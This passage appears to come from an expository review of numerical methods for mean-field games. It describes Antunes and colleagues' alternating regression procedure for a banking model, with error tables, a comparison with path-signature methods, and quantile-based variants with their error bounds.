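But the reserves depend on S_t, so nobody can simulate them before knowing it. They also depend on a quantity Y_t, which measures how much an extra unit of reserves would cost the bank later and is a conditional expectation of future events. Antunes and colleagues start with a guess and repeat the following steps:

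1. Simulate the reserves, using S and Y from the previous round.
2. Fit a new S to the simulated reserves by squared error.
3. Fit a new Y by squared error to the final cost term plus the terms accumulated along the way, calculated with the previous round's Y.
4. Average the results with those of the previous round, to prevent large swings.

Every target comes from quantities that are fixed during the fit, so the variance of the target can't distort the result. (The method also fits two further quantities, which describe how Y responds to the shocks, in the same way.)

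The banking model has an exact solution, so Antunes and colleagues can measure their errors. The table shows the mean error of S_t. In the versions with more dimensions, each dimension is an independent copy of the model.

| Rounds | 1 dimension | 5 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0382 | 0.1260 | 0.2400 |
| 50 | 0.0045 | 0.0301 | 0.0587 |
| 100 | 0.0036 | 0.0282 | 0.0499 |
| 250 | 0.0047 | 0.0218 | 0.0443 |

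For comparison, the true S_t has a standard deviation of 0.3 in each dimension at time 1. In one dimension, the error stops falling after about 50 rounds. The error in ten dimensions is the length of a vector with ten components, so it would be larger even if each component were as accurate as the one-dimensional estimate. After adjusting for this, the typical error per dimension is about 2.5 times as large as in one dimension.

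The benchmark tests the alternating procedure properly, but it is a weak test of the recurrent network because a network without memory could learn the exact S_t. Each bank's pull towards the average cancels out over the population, so S_t is 0.3 times the current value of the shared shock. Antunes and colleagues also solve a model of economic growth in which average capital determines the interest rate, but that model has no exact solution to compare with.

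Hu and co-authors (2025) encode the shared path differently, through its *signature*, a list of numbers that starts with the total change in each coordinate and continues with integrals of the coordinates against each other. Adding further levels of integrals describes the path better, but the list grows quickly. For time and ten shocks, the first three levels contain 11 + 121 + 1,331 = 1,463 numbers, although a compressed version is shorter. Antunes and colleagues avoid choosing a length by training a network directly on the path, and report errors similar in size to those of Hu and co-authors. The signature method has the advantage that agents can respond to features of the population that aren't elicitable.

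The elicitability approach can still handle functionals other than the mean. In a variant of the banking model, each bank's reserves move towards the 60% quantile of the population instead of the average. Only the score for S changes, from squared error to the pinball loss with α = 0.6. Antunes and colleagues also print a version of this loss with the indicator reversed, which would give the 40% quantile. In a normal distribution, the 60% quantile is about a quarter of a standard deviation above the mean, so the banks always move towards a level above their own average and reserves drift upwards, as the simulations show.

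Quantiles make the error analysis harder, because a small change in a distribution can move a quantile a long way. If the harbour damage is 0 with probability slightly above 0.6 and 10 otherwise, moving a tiny amount of probability from 0 to 10 changes the 60% quantile from 0 to 10. Antunes and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the density near the quantile is at least some c > 0. If W is the root mean square distance by which one has to move the probability to turn one distribution into the other, the mean changes by at most W. For small W, they prove that the quantile changes by at most

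$$\left(\frac{3}{c}\right)^{1/3} W^{2/3} .$$

With c = 1 and W = 0.001, the mean can change by at most 0.001, but the bound for the quantile is 0.014.

This affects the bounds for the alternating procedure, which rely on dividing the time span into short intervals. When S is a mean and every fit is exact, the contribution of the initial guess shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. The bounds also include the errors at the ends of the intervals, so they don't prove convergence by themselves. With a quantile, an additional constant remains regardless of the number of rounds. Using shorter intervals reduces this constant but requires more intervals, and the bound on the accumulated network error grows exponentially with their number.
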